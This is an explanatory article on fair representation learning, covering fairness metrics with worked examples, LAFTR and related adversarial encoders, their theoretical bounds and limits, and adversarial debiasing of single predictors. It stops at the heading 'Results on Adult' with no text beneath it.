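# Fair representation learning by transfer across tasks: what it assumes about source and target data, and how it compares with adversarial debiasing

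## Sharing data for prediction tasks that are not yet known

Fair representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that convert records about people into a form containing little information about a sensitive attribute (a group membership, such as sex, race or age band, that should not influence decisions). The converted record is called a representation, and the function that produces it is called an encoder. The data holder trains the encoder once, keeps the raw records and shares only the representations, which other people use to train ordinary prediction models. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel et al., 2013) introduced the idea. The hope is that any model trained on the representations, for any purpose, will treat the groups more or less alike.

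A data holder who shares records with others may not know what they intend to predict. The holder often lacks the labels (the true outcomes that a model should predict) and has no say over how the models are trained. In the more familiar problem of constraining a single model, whoever trains it has the labels and can add a fairness term to the training objective.

### Owners, users and regulators

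*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) takes its example from online advertising. The ad network x+1 tracked visitors' browsing, location and shopping and sorted each visitor into one of 66 market segments, which the bank Capital One used to choose which credit card to show. Dwork and colleagues trusted the network, which they called the data owner, but assumed as little as possible about the motives of the bank, which they called the vendor.

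McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, added a regulator. In their lending example a credit bureau owns the data, a bank uses it and a government authority oversees fair use. The bureau encodes the records and reports to the authority how unfair any decision based on them could be; it reports to the bank how much predictive value the encoding has cost. The bureau need not hold the labels, which is realistic, since the record of who repaid past loans often belongs to the bank. (Much of the literature says "producer" for owner, and "vendor" or "consumer" for user.)

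All three parties can belong to one company. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a firm whose leadership sets the fairness criteria, whose data team encodes the customer records, and whose engineering, sales and marketing teams build models from them. If the modelling teams worked from raw data, the leadership would have to audit every model separately, which would soon become too expensive.

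Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, distinguish two types of user that a data owner might worry about. An indifferent user wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair, while an adversarial user tries to discriminate. A limit on how much an adversarial user can discriminate also covers an indifferent one, because it applies to the worst possible result. The guarantee in *FARE* (2022), a paper on provable limits to unfairness, therefore extends to any classifier that a user trains, whatever the user's motives.

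That protection makes the data less useful, and the loss grows with the number of users. *Incentives Needed for Low-Cost Fair Lateral Data Reuse* (Maio and Chaintreau, 2020) models a data broker that publishes one dataset to many firms. To conceal group membership, the broker must give some people from different groups the same published value, and every firm must then treat those people identically. With one firm the loss may be small, because the broker can merge people whom the firm would have treated alike anyway. If ten firms each ask an unrelated yes-or-no question, there are 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and two people who match on one question will probably differ on others. In the model, the loss from equal treatment itself grows linearly with the number of firms, while the additional loss from concealing group membership grows exponentially.

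One alternative is to publish data from which the most profitable selection of people is also a fair one. This works only if firms seek profit and the broker knows something about how they make it. A new firm with a different aim could still choose unfairly. Hiding group membership can also fail when users combine datasets. Suppose one dataset contains a random bit for each person and another contains the same bit, flipped for members of one group. Someone with both datasets can identify every member of the group, although neither dataset reveals membership on its own.

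### Measuring unequal treatment

Take a lender who approves or refuses 100 applicants from each of two groups. The counts are invented.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay, and approved | 54 | 21 |
| Would default | 40 | 70 |
| Would default, and approved | 6 | 7 |
| All approved | 60 | 28 |

The base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 0.60 in group 0 and 0.30 in group 1.

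The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, here 0.60 − 0.28 = 0.32. With more than two groups, Pouget and colleagues take the largest difference between any pair.

The equalized odds gap instead compares the two groups' error rates. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves, which is 6/40 = 0.15 in group 0 and 7/70 = 0.10 in group 1. The false negative rate is the share of repayers whom the lender refuses, which is 6/60 = 0.10 in group 0 and 9/30 = 0.30 in group 1. Madras and colleagues add the absolute differences to get 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. This sum can reach 2, so it is not comparable with figures from papers that average the two differences (0.125 here) or report only the larger one (0.20).

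Equal opportunity uses only one of the two differences. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined both this criterion and equalized odds. It applies equal opportunity to people with the advantaged outcome, here the repayers, so the gap is 0.20. Madras and colleagues treat the label 0 as the advantaged outcome and compare false positive rates, which would give a gap of 0.05 from the same table. Both choices are valid, but a reader has to know which one a paper made.

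Demographic parity has two well-known faults. It can penalize a perfect predictor: a lender with perfect foresight would approve 60 people from group 0 and 30 from group 1, for a gap of 0.30 with no errors. It can also be satisfied by a lender who approves 30 repayers from group 0 and 30 defaulters from group 1, which gives a demographic parity gap of zero but an equalized odds gap of about 0.93. Hardt and colleagues make both objections in general terms and prefer criteria that a perfect predictor always satisfies.

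But equalized odds treats the recorded labels as correct. McNamara and colleagues note that where past decisions were biased, a measure that ignores them may be more suitable. Equalized odds also depends on the labels of a particular task, which the data owner may never see, whereas demographic parity involves only the prediction and the group, so it makes sense before anyone has chosen a task.

A data owner cannot avoid choosing between the parity condition and the odds condition by requiring both. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that, when base rates differ, features satisfying both carry no predictive signal. Parity requires the representation to have the same distribution in both groups, and the odds condition requires this separately among repayers and among defaulters. Each group is a mixture of repayers and defaulters, in different proportions. The two mixtures can be identical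 only if the representation has the same distribution for repayers as for defaulters, and then it cannot tell them apart.

### Why deleting the sensitive column is not enough

Removing the column for race or sex before sharing a file may not prevent disparities between groups, because other columns can be correlated with it. Suppose a town has two postcodes and 1,000 residents from each of two ethnic groups. The southern postcode has 800 members of group 0 and 200 of group 1, and the northern one has 200 of group 0 and 800 of group 1. A bank receives the file without the ethnicity column, finds that southern residents have repaid more often, and approves everyone in the south and nobody in the north. It therefore approves 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, a demographic parity gap of 0.60. A bank that wanted to discriminate could also guess each applicant's group from the postcode and be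 right four times in five.

Lenders did something close to this through redlining, refusing or restricting financial services in particular neighbourhoods because the residents were poor or people of colour. Dwork and colleagues treat redlining as a case of redundant encoding, in which other columns jointly reveal the one that the owner removed. Those columns can look harmless. One study they cite found a threshold for predicting whether a man is interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends. Deleting the postcode as well would therefore not be enough to hide the group, and it would discard any legitimate information the postcode held. An encoder has to alter the columns together so that their combination no longer reveals the group.

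The problem has grown as it has become common to train one large model and reuse its internal features for many purposes. *FairNVT* (2026), which concerns image models, describes sensitive information that others can recover when they reuse such features. Information that a separately trained model can still recover in this way is called leakage. A related reason for working on the features themselves, given by Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) in *KINDER*, is that a fairness constraint optimised for one task may not carry over to another.

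### Three points of intervention

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by when they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model learns, and post-processing adjusts a trained model. Of the 341 publications it covers, 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with 70 counted in more than one category.

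Learning fair representations is a pre-processing method, while adversarial debiasing is an in-processing method, as *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) classifies it. Adversarial debiasing trains a predictor for one task against a second model that tries to infer the sensitive attribute from the predictor's output. The practical difference is that adversarial debiasing depends on the cooperation of the party training the predictor, who must want a fair result, have the task's labels and the sensitive attribute, and train again for each new task.

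Post-processing has similar requirements. The method of Hardt and colleagues takes an existing score and applies a different approval threshold, sometimes a randomised one, to each group. It does not change the original training, but whoever applies it must know each applicant's group when making the decision. If the data owner does not trust the bank and withholds the sensitive column, the bank cannot use this method.

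Encoding the data before sharing it requires no cooperation from the user, but it also restricts users who would have behaved well. McNamara and colleagues call this loss, measured against a single trusted party with full access to the sensitive attribute, the "cost of mistrust". If such a party exists and has only one task, there is little reason to accept this loss.

### Testing an encoder on a new task

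Some encoders learn with the help of labels from a task that the owner happens to have, the source task. The test of a shareable representation is how it performs on a target task, a new one that somebody solves later. Madras and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Learn the encoder from the raw records, the sensitive attribute and the source labels.
2. Freeze it, so that nothing in the later steps can change it.
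3. Encode fresh records and train a downstream classifier on them to predict the target labels, with no fairness constraint.
4. Measure the accuracy and the fairness gaps of the encoder and classifier together on held-out data.

The third step simulates an indifferent user, so it does not by itself show what a determined one could achieve. McNamara and colleagues warn that a user may even have an incentive to pick a weak learning method, because it can make the representation look fairer than it is.

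Many papers test a representation only on its source task. Pouget and colleagues object that such a test cannot distinguish a rich representation from a useless one. A data owner could replace each person's representation with a single bit, the classifier's prediction for the source task, without changing accuracy or fairness, but that bit would be of little use for other tasks. On this view, learning a representation and scoring it only on its source task is effectively in-processing.

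*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) follows the same routine on census data, comparing several encodings of the records for Alabama. For two of them, the experimenters fit the encoding on the training records and apply it to both the training and test records. They then train a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each version, and on the raw data for comparison.

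### The datasets that recur

Most of the experiments use data from three sources. One is Adult, which holds 48,842 records from the 1994 Current Population Survey, a US household survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that use the dataset and found that the threshold was a poor choice. It was at the 76th percentile of income overall but the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so a model can score well on those groups by predicting a low income for nearly everyone in them. When they rebuilt the data with exact incomes and moved the threshold, reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more near $25,000 than near $50,000.

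Heritage Health comes from a prize competition that a Californian health network launched in 2011. According to *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, the core data cover three years of de-identified insurance claims for 113,000 patients. The usual source task is to predict whether a patient's Charlson Index is above zero. The index scores serious illnesses to indicate the risk of death. The sensitive attribute is age. The target tasks are to predict whether the patient claimed for a given group of conditions. Madras and colleagues use the ten most common groups, whose base rates run from 9% to 60%. They divide patients at age 70, whereas Pouget and colleagues divide them at 60, so the gaps in the two papers do not measure quite the same thing.

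Ding and colleagues proposed the American Community Survey tasks as a replacement for Adult. The five tasks draw on a much larger census survey and predict income above $50,000, public health insurance, a change of address within the year, employment, and a commute longer than 20 minutes. The national versions for 2018 range from about 621,000 records for the address task to 3.2 million for employment, and all of them include age, race and sex. Because several labels describe the same people, an experimenter can train an encoder with one label and test it on another. Pouget and colleagues did this with 183,896 Californians, using income above $50,000 as the source task and four other facts about earnings and work as targets.

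## How a shareable fair representation is learned

An encoder for shared data must keep the information that users will need and remove whatever reveals a person's group. Most methods preserve information by penalising the encoder when the original record or a known label cannot be predicted well from the representation. They differ mainly in how they measure the group information that remains.

### Prototypes and three losses

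Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, describe each person by their resemblance to a small set of prototypes. A prototype is a point in the same space as the records. If the columns were age and income, a prototype would be an invented person with some age and some income. The encoder measures the distance d from a record to each of the K prototypes and turns the distances into probabilities, so that nearer prototypes get more weight:

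P(prototype k) = exp(−dₖ) / [exp(−d₁) + … + exp(−d_K)]

With two prototypes at distances 1 and 2, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. This list of probabilities is the person's representation.

Training moves the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three losses. The parity loss is the sum, over all prototypes, of the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities. If the averages for three prototypes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 0 and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in group 1, the parity loss is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. The reconstruction loss is the squared error when the model rebuilds each record as an average of the prototypes, weighted by that person's probabilities. Each prototype also has a score between 0 and 1. A person's predicted label is the average of these scores, weighted by the same probabilities, and the prediction loss compares it with the source label.

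The parity loss does not include decisions because Zemel and colleagues had in mind an impartial party who builds the encoder and a vendor who can act only on its output. The loss still constrains a vendor who also predicts by giving each prototype a score. Whatever scores the vendor picks, a group's average prediction then depends only on the group's average probabilities, so groups with the same average probabilities get the same average prediction. In the example above, the vendor creates the largest gap by scoring the first prototype 1 and the others 0, which gives average predictions of 0.5 and 0.4. This gap of 0.1 is half the parity loss.

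This argument works only for weighted averages. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues pointed out in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015) that two groups can have the same average but very different distributions. Suppose half of group 0 has probability 1 for some prototype and the other half has probability 0, while everyone in group 1 has probability 0.5. The averages are equal, so this prototype adds nothing to the parity loss. Yet a bank that approves only people with a probability above 0.9 would approve half of group 0 and nobody in group 1, and anyone could tell a person's group from the probability. The owner could prevent this by drawing one prototype at random for each person and sharing only the draw, but a single draw holds much less information. In a small transfer test, Zemel and colleagues used the full list of probabilities.

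The distance is also learned. Each column has its own weight, and the weights can differ between the two groups, because the same quality may mean different things in different communities. Zemel and colleagues give the example of university admissions, where high grades in economics may predict success in one community and excellence in sports may predict it in another. The encoder therefore uses the sensitive attribute to choose the weights, although the representation it produces is meant to hide that attribute.

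A retrospective talk at ICML, the conference that published the paper, summarised the paper's aims as maximising MI(Z, Y) + MI(Z, X) − MI(Z, S), where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Z is the representation, Y the label, X the record and S the sensitive attribute (A elsewhere). Later methods mostly keep this structure and change how they estimate the last term.

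### Comparing whole distributions

Louizos and colleagues compared distributions with a formula. They started from the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder turns each record into a random draw, the representation, and a decoder rebuilds the record from it. They gave the decoder the sensitive attribute as an extra input, so the representation doesn't have to contain it, and built the model on the assumption that the representation and the sensitive attribute are independent.

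Some dependence on the sensitive attribute can survive, particularly when the label is correlated with it. An encoder that learns to keep information about income will also keep some information about sex. Louizos and colleagues therefore added a penalty, maximum mean discrepancy, which averages many functions of the representation within each group and measures how far apart the groups' averages are. With a suitable family of functions and unlimited data, the penalty reaches zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it would detect the group whose probabilities are all 0.5. In practice, they approximated it with 500 random functions. On the Adult dataset, the prototype method had the highest accuracy and the smallest gap in its predictions, but a random forest could still recover the sensitive attribute from its representations. The variational method removed the attribute more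 effectively.

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) replaced the formula with another neural network, an adversary trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation. If a well-trained adversary does no better than chance, the representation contains little group information. Edwards and Storkey adapted the idea from domain adaptation, which aims to make a model trained on one kind of data work on another. There, the adversary is trained to tell which kind of data an example came from.

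The encoder could defeat any adversary by giving everyone the same representation, so Edwards and Storkey also included losses for reconstruction and prediction. Ideally they would have trained the adversary to perfection before each change to the encoder, but they called that unrealistic and alternated single training steps for the two, as others had done with adversarial networks that generate images. The encoder gets only a weak signal about how to improve if the adversary is too good, and a useless one if it is too poor. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90% and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped. Their method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than the prototype method over most of the range they tested, on Adult and on hospital readmission records.

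### Four networks and one objective

Madras and colleagues built on this design in LAFTR, short for Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations. It has four neural networks:

- The encoder turns a record, with or without the sensitive attribute, into the representation Z.
- The classifier predicts the source label from Z, standing in for an indifferent user.
- The decoder rebuilds the record from Z and the sensitive attribute.
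- The representation adversary predicts the sensitive attribute from Z, standing in for an adversarial user.

The owner needs only the encoder once training is over and can discard the rest. During training, the four networks share one objective:

total = α × classification loss + β × reconstruction loss + γ × adversary's score

The encoder, classifier and decoder change their parameters to make the total smaller, and the adversary changes its own to make it larger. The weights α, β and γ set the balance between accuracy on the source task, preservation of the record and fairness. For example, a change to the encoder that raises the classification loss by 0.02 and lowers the adversary's score by 0.05 is worth making when α and γ are both 1. It is not worth making when γ is 0.1. Setting α or β to zero removes that part of the objective. (Edwards and Storkey use the same letters differently: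 their α weights reconstruction, β the adversary and γ prediction.)

For each batch of 64 records, the encoder, classifier and decoder take one step to reduce the training objective while the adversary stays fixed, and then the adversary takes one step to increase it while the others stay fixed. Madras and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the data. The networks were small, with a single hidden layer of 8 units for Adult and 20 for Heritage Health.

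The main change from Edwards and Storkey is that Madras and colleagues score the adversary differently for each fairness metric. Accuracy here means the share of a group whose sensitive attribute the adversary predicts correctly.

| Metric | Adversary's input | Adversary's score | What a best score of zero would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Z | accuracy on group 0 + accuracy on group 1 − 1 | Z has the same distribution in both groups |
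| Equalized odds | Z and the label | sum of accuracies on the four combinations of group and label − 2 | Z has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label |
| Equal opportunity | Z and the label | sum of accuracies on the two groups, label 0 only, − 1 | the same, but only among people with label 0 |

An adversary that always predicts group 0 is correct for all of group 0 and none of group 1, so its parity score is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Random guessing also scores 0 on average, and an adversary that is always correct scores 1.

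### Why the best adversary limits every classifier

For demographic parity, Madras and colleagues prove that no yes-or-no classifier working from Z can have a gap larger than the score of the best possible adversary. The proof turns any classifier into an adversary:

1. Take any classifier. Suppose it approves a share p₀ of group 0 and a smaller share p₁ of group 1, so that its demographic parity gap is p₀ − p₁.
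2. Build an adversary that answers the opposite. When the classifier outputs 1 (approve), the adversary outputs 0, meaning group 0. When the classifier outputs 0 (refuse), the adversary outputs 1, meaning group 1.
3. This adversary is right about the approved members of group 0, a share p₀, and about the refused members of group 1, a share 1 − p₁. Its score is p₀ + (1 − p₁) − 1, which equals p₀ − p₁. That is exactly the classifier's gap.
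4. The best possible adversary scores at least as high as this one, so its score is at least as large as the gap.

If the classifier approves group 1 more often, the adversary copies its answers instead of reversing them, and the result is the same.

The lender in the earlier table approved 60% of group 0 and 28% of group 1. An adversary that guesses "group 0" for every approved applicant and "group 1" for every refused applicant is right for 60% of group 0 and 72% of group 1. Its score is 0.60 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.32, which equals the lender's demographic parity gap.

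Suppose the best possible adversary for some representation is right about 70% of group 0 and 75% of group 1. The gap in approval rates between the groups can then be at most 0.70 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.45. No user of this representation can approve 80% of one group and 30% of the other, because an adversary that guessed group from those decisions would score 0.80 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.50, which is more than the best adversary scores. A user can reach the limit by approving everyone the best adversary assigns to group 0, which is 70% of group 0 and 25% of group 1.

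The bound on the gap equals twice the adversary's average accuracy across the two groups, minus 1. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, an owner therefore needs a representation on which even the best possible adversary averages no more than 52.5%, hardly better than guessing.

The proof uses no labels and assumes nothing about what the classifier predicts, so it covers target tasks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as the people in them come from the same population. It also extends to classifiers that output a probability, if the user treats that probability as the chance of approval.

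### The equalized odds version

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the label, so it can use different rules for repayers and defaulters. For each label, the proof builds an adversary from the classifier by copying or reversing its answers, depending on which group has the higher error rate.

In the lender's table, 15% of defaulters in group 0 got approval and 10% of those in group 1. Among defaulters, the adversary guesses "group 0" for the approved and "group 1" for the refused, and is right about 15% of group 0 and 90% of group 1. The same rule among repayers is right about 90% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. The score is 0.15 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.30 − 2 = 0.25, which is the lender's equalized odds gap. The best possible adversary must again do at least as well. (Readers who check the published proof will find slips in the third of the four terms, which should be the adversary's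 accuracy on members of group 0 with label 1. They do not affect the argument.)

Unlike the parity bound, the equalized odds bound covers a classifier only when the user measures its errors against the label that the adversary received. This restriction matters for sharing data. If the adversary trained with a patient's Charlson Index, the theorem does not limit the equalized odds gap of a classifier that predicts insurance claims for heart disease.

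The adversaries in these proofs use only the classifier's output and, for equalized odds, the label. Madras and colleagues conclude that an output adversary, if optimal, only adds the classifier's gap to the training loss. An adversary that takes Z as input can also detect group information that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose Z consists of two numbers, one unrelated to the group and one equal to it, and the source classifier uses only the first. The classifier's gap is zero, so an output adversary detects no unfairness. A representation adversary scores 1 because it can get the group from the second number, as could any later user of Z.

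### Groups of unequal size

Edwards and Storkey trained their adversary with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, averaged over everyone in the data. Madras and colleagues averaged the adversary's errors within each group first, so that a small group counts as much as a large one. They call this a group-normalized loss, and they illustrate the difference with a representation that can take only two values. For 1,000 people, their example looks like this:

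| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 920 | 30 |
| Z = 1 | 30 | 20 |

An adversary trained with cross-entropy learns the proportion of group 1 at each value of Z, which is 30 out of 950 (3%) when Z = 0 and 20 out of 50 (40%) when Z = 1. Both are below half, so it always predicts group 0. This is correct for 95% of people, but the adversary's parity score is zero, which suggests that the representation is perfectly safe.

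A classifier that approves only people with Z = 0 would approve 920 of the 950 people in group 0 (97%) and 30 of the 50 in group 1 (60%), a gap of 0.37. Under the group-normalized loss, the adversary learns to guess "group 1" whenever Z = 1 and "group 0" otherwise. It is correct for 97% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so its score is 0.97 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.37, the same as the gap.

The example slightly understates how well cross-entropy works, since an encoder trained against it would still respond to the difference between 3% and 40%. But even if the adversary's outputs are treated as probabilities, their score is only about 0.14. Cross-entropy measures how accurate the probabilities are across the whole population, while the theorem requires the largest difference between the groups. However, the group-normalized loss can be hard to optimise, and Madras and colleagues left open whether something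 else would work better.

### Why transfer needs reconstruction

When the source task is the only task, the objective does not need a reconstruction term. The classification loss trains the encoder to keep whatever helps predict the source label, and the adversary's score trains it to remove anything that reveals the group. But neither trains it to keep other information. Suppose the source label is income and one column records how far a person travels to work. If distance is a weak predictor of income but reveals something about sex, the encoder does best to discard it, and a transport planner who later wants to predict commuting times will find nothing useful in the representation.

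The reconstruction loss gives the encoder a reason to keep such a column, as far as it can without revealing the group. The decoder receives the sensitive attribute separately, so the encoder does not have to store it for the record to be recoverable. For their transfer experiments, Madras and colleagues set β to 1. They found that setting α to 0, so that the source classifier played no part, worked better than keeping it. With these weights, LAFTR gave smaller equalized odds gaps on Heritage Health than methods that adjust only a source classifier. (The original paper describes this setting as "g = 0". In his thesis, Creager (2023), *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, a co-author of LAFTR, corrected it to α = 0.)

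Setting α = 0 removes the classifier from LAFTR, but the equalized odds and equal opportunity adversaries still take the source label as an input. A data owner can train LAFTR without any task labels only by setting α = 0 and using the parity adversary.

Louizos and colleagues warned that if the label and the sensitive attribute are correlated, an encoder that never uses the label may produce representations that are useless for predicting it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, kept the source label when they trained LAFTR on Adult and Heritage Health, because leaving it out made performance much worse. But when they moved from predicting the Charlson Index to predicting age, with sex as the sensitive attribute, LAFTR and most of the other methods trained with the source label gave the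 least accurate predictions. Training with a related label can help if the data owner knows roughly what users will want to predict, but otherwise relying on reconstruction is probably safer.

### Results on Adult

Madras and colleagues first tested LAFTR on Adult's income task alone, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They set α = 1 and β = 0, which removed reconstruction, and varied γ from 0.1 to 4. They trained encoders with each of the three adversary scores, froze them and trained ordinary classifiers on the representations. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained seven classifiers from different random starting points each time and reported the median.

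The adversary designed for a fairness metric tended to give the best trade-off between accuracy and that metric, especially when the fairness gap was small. For demographic parity, the group-normalized adversary also did better than the cross-entropy adversary of Edwards and Storkey at small gaps. Elsewhere the results were less consistent, which Madras and colleagues attributed to the instability of adversarial training.

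The slides for *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferrable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) plot accuracy against fairness gaps on the Adult dataset. Across demographic parity gaps from about 0.175 down to about 0.025, accuracy ranges from 0.80 to 0.85. Across a similar range of equalized odds gaps, it ranges only from about 0.84 to 0.85. Reducing the parity gap therefore lowered accuracy by at most about five percentage points, and reducing the equalized odds gap lowered it by at most about one. This difference is expected because the base rate on Adult is higher for men than for women, so a perfect predictor would violate demographic parity but satisfy equalized odds.

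These results support using a separate score for each metric, but they come from one dataset. The plotted curves keep only the best combinations of accuracy and fairness from many settings of γ, so they show every method at its best. The source and test tasks were also the same, so the experiment did not test transfer.

### The theorem and the trained network

The theorem refers to the best possible adversary, which training never produces. In the Adult experiments, the adversary was a network with one hidden layer of 8 units that took one training step for each encoder step and learned from a limited sample. A bank could train a much larger model on the fixed representation for as long as it liked.

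If the trained adversary is weaker than the best possible one, the representation looks safer than it is. For example, if the best adversary would score 0.45 and the trained one reaches only 0.30, the owner might promise a gap of no more than 0.30 while a user could produce one of 0.45. Madras and colleagues recognise this danger and ask for the strongest adversary possible, but an owner cannot tell from a low score alone whether the encoder is good or the adversary is poor.

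Several later papers encountered this problem in practice. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022), which proposes a more stable training method, warns that a strong adversary may still find sensitive information that a weak one missed. It suggests training against a series of increasingly strong adversaries. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that new classifiers could still recover sensitive attributes after adversarial training, although their accuracy usually fell as the fairness weight rose. It says the attributes remained recoverable because the adversaries had too little capacity and because some attributes were correlated with the target, so an encoder could not remove them without losing some information needed for prediction.

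Even if the adversary is strong enough, an encoder trained on a limited sample may hide the group less well for people outside that sample. Luo and colleagues tested this by training LAFTR and several other methods 20 times each on different random samples. They set limits on the demographic parity gap, ranging from 0.04 to 0.16 on Adult, and tuned each method to stay within them on validation data. LAFTR could meet the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data for the same task. Failures were more common with tighter limits, and more common still when the downstream classifier tried to predict the sensitive attribute itself.

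Their own method trains a separate adversary after the encoder, runs a statistical test on held-out records, and returns no encoder if the test fails. The test accounts for the limited sample, but the guarantee still assumes an optimal adversary, which they too can only approximate.

Other methods change the adversary's role or remove it, and *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) describes two of them. In MaxEnt-ARL, the encoder is trained to make the adversary as uncertain as possible instead of making it wrong, because a user could reverse the answers of a reliably wrong adversary and learn as much as from a reliably right one. Fair Normalizing Flows uses an encoder that lets the owner calculate the exact probability of each representation. The owner can then work out a limit on the gap of any downstream classifier without training an adversary.

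## Adversarial debiasing of a single predictor

A bank that trains its own model for one decision only has to stop that model's predictions from depending on the applicant's group, rather than also control what others might build from its data. For this purpose, *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) trains a predictor, which estimates the label from the record, together with an output adversary, which is trained to infer the sensitive attribute from the predictor's output.

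### What the adversary receives

The adversary's input depends on the fairness definition. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the prediction. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label. When base rates differ between groups, the label itself reveals something about group membership, so the predictor can only change what its prediction reveals beyond that. For equal opportunity, the adversary receives only the prediction but trains only on people with one chosen label, such as those who repaid.

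"Prediction" here means a score, such as a probability of 0.83. A final yes or no would not work, because training requires computing how a small change in the predictor's weights would affect the adversary. The label and the sensitive attribute can both be continuous, so the same method could predict a salary without revealing age in years. The predictor can be any model trained by gradient steps, from logistic regression to a large neural network, and usually takes the sensitive attribute as an input.

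### The weight update, term by term

A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each weight grows, and ordinary training moves the weights the opposite way. The adversary trains like this, on its own loss. The predictor's update involves two gradients, both taken with respect to the predictor's weights: g, the gradient of its task loss, and h, the gradient of the adversary's loss. The predictor moves against

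g − proj_h g − αh

The first term improves the predictions. The second, proj_h g, is the part of g along h. Subtracting it leaves a direction that has no immediate effect on the adversary's loss. The third raises the adversary's loss, at a rate that α controls.

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (1, 2), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. For small steps, the losses change as follows per unit of step size.

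| Terms used | Result | Change in task loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | (1, 2) | −5 | −1 |
| g − αh | (0.5, 2) | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| g − proj_h g | (0, 2) | −4 | 0 |
| g − proj_h g − αh | (−0.5, 2) | −3.5 | +0.5 |

Ordinary training, in the first row, makes the predictions more revealing. Subtracting αh alone also makes them more revealing, because α is too small. In this example α would have to exceed 1, and the necessary value changes from step to step. With the projection, any positive α is enough. The update in the third row is not sufficient either. Zhang and colleagues expected a predictor that never works against the adversary to drift into helping it, because each step uses a random batch of data.

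The projection removes the part of g that lies along the adversary's gradient, even when that part would help with debiasing. If g were (−1, 2), ordinary training would raise the adversary's loss while improving the predictions, but the projection would remove the part of the update that raises that loss.

### The convergence argument

Zhang and colleagues prove that if both models converge, the adversary gains nothing from looking at the prediction. The steps are:

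1. The adversary has stopped improving, so its loss is no higher than if it ignored the prediction.
2. The predictor has also stopped, so the adversary's loss is at least as high as it would be if the predictor gave everyone the same output.
3. When everyone has the same output, no adversary can do better than one that ignores it.
4. The adversary's loss is therefore exactly what it would be if it ignored the prediction.

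The second step shows why the projection matters in theory as well. The two remaining parts of the update are at right angles, so they cannot cancel each other, and training can settle only where h is zero. Without the projection, it could settle where g equals αh, a compromise in which the predictions still contain some information about the group.

The best possible adversary, scored by cross-entropy, has a loss equal to the uncertainty about the group that remains once the prediction is known. If knowing the prediction doesn't reduce that uncertainty, the prediction and the group are independent, which is demographic parity. The same reasoning within each label gives equalized odds. A weaker adversary gives a weaker guarantee. For example, an adversary that can only fit straight lines can rule out only a linear relationship between the prediction and the group.

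The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that most uses of neural networks don't meet these conditions, and they don't prove that training converges. The result also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a predictor that gives everyone the same answer satisfies it too.

### A simulation and word analogies

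The first experiment uses simulated people. Each has a group r, which is 0 or 1, and an unobserved quality whose average equals r. The inputs are r and u, a noisy measurement of the quality, and the label depends on another noisy measurement. Ordinary logistic regression produced the score 0.7u + 0.7r (before conversion to a probability), which averages 0 in group 0 and 1.4 in group 1. With a demographic parity adversary, the score became 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, which averages 0.6 in both groups. The negative weight on r cancels the difference in u, which is higher on average in group 1. Deleting r would have left that difference in place.

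The second experiment used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words so that words with similar uses have similar lists. The task was to complete analogies such as "man is to woman as he is to …". Zhang and colleagues took ten pairs of male and female words and found the main direction in which the words in each pair differ. The adversary was trained to predict how far the correct answer lay along this gender direction. The predictor computed the usual answer and then subtracted the answer's component along a single learned direction w.

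Without the adversary, w was nearly perpendicular to the gender direction, with a dot product of 0.08. With the adversary, the dot product rose to 0.55, so only part of the gender component was removed. If the gender direction has length 1, a vector pointing along it would keep about 70% of its gender component. For "he is to she as doctor is to …", the nearest answers changed from nurse, nanny and fiancée to nurse, obstetrician and pediatrician. Nurse stayed first because it was already the closest word to doctor in those embeddings. The analogy results are a list of example completions, with no score for the whole set of analogies.

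### Results on Adult

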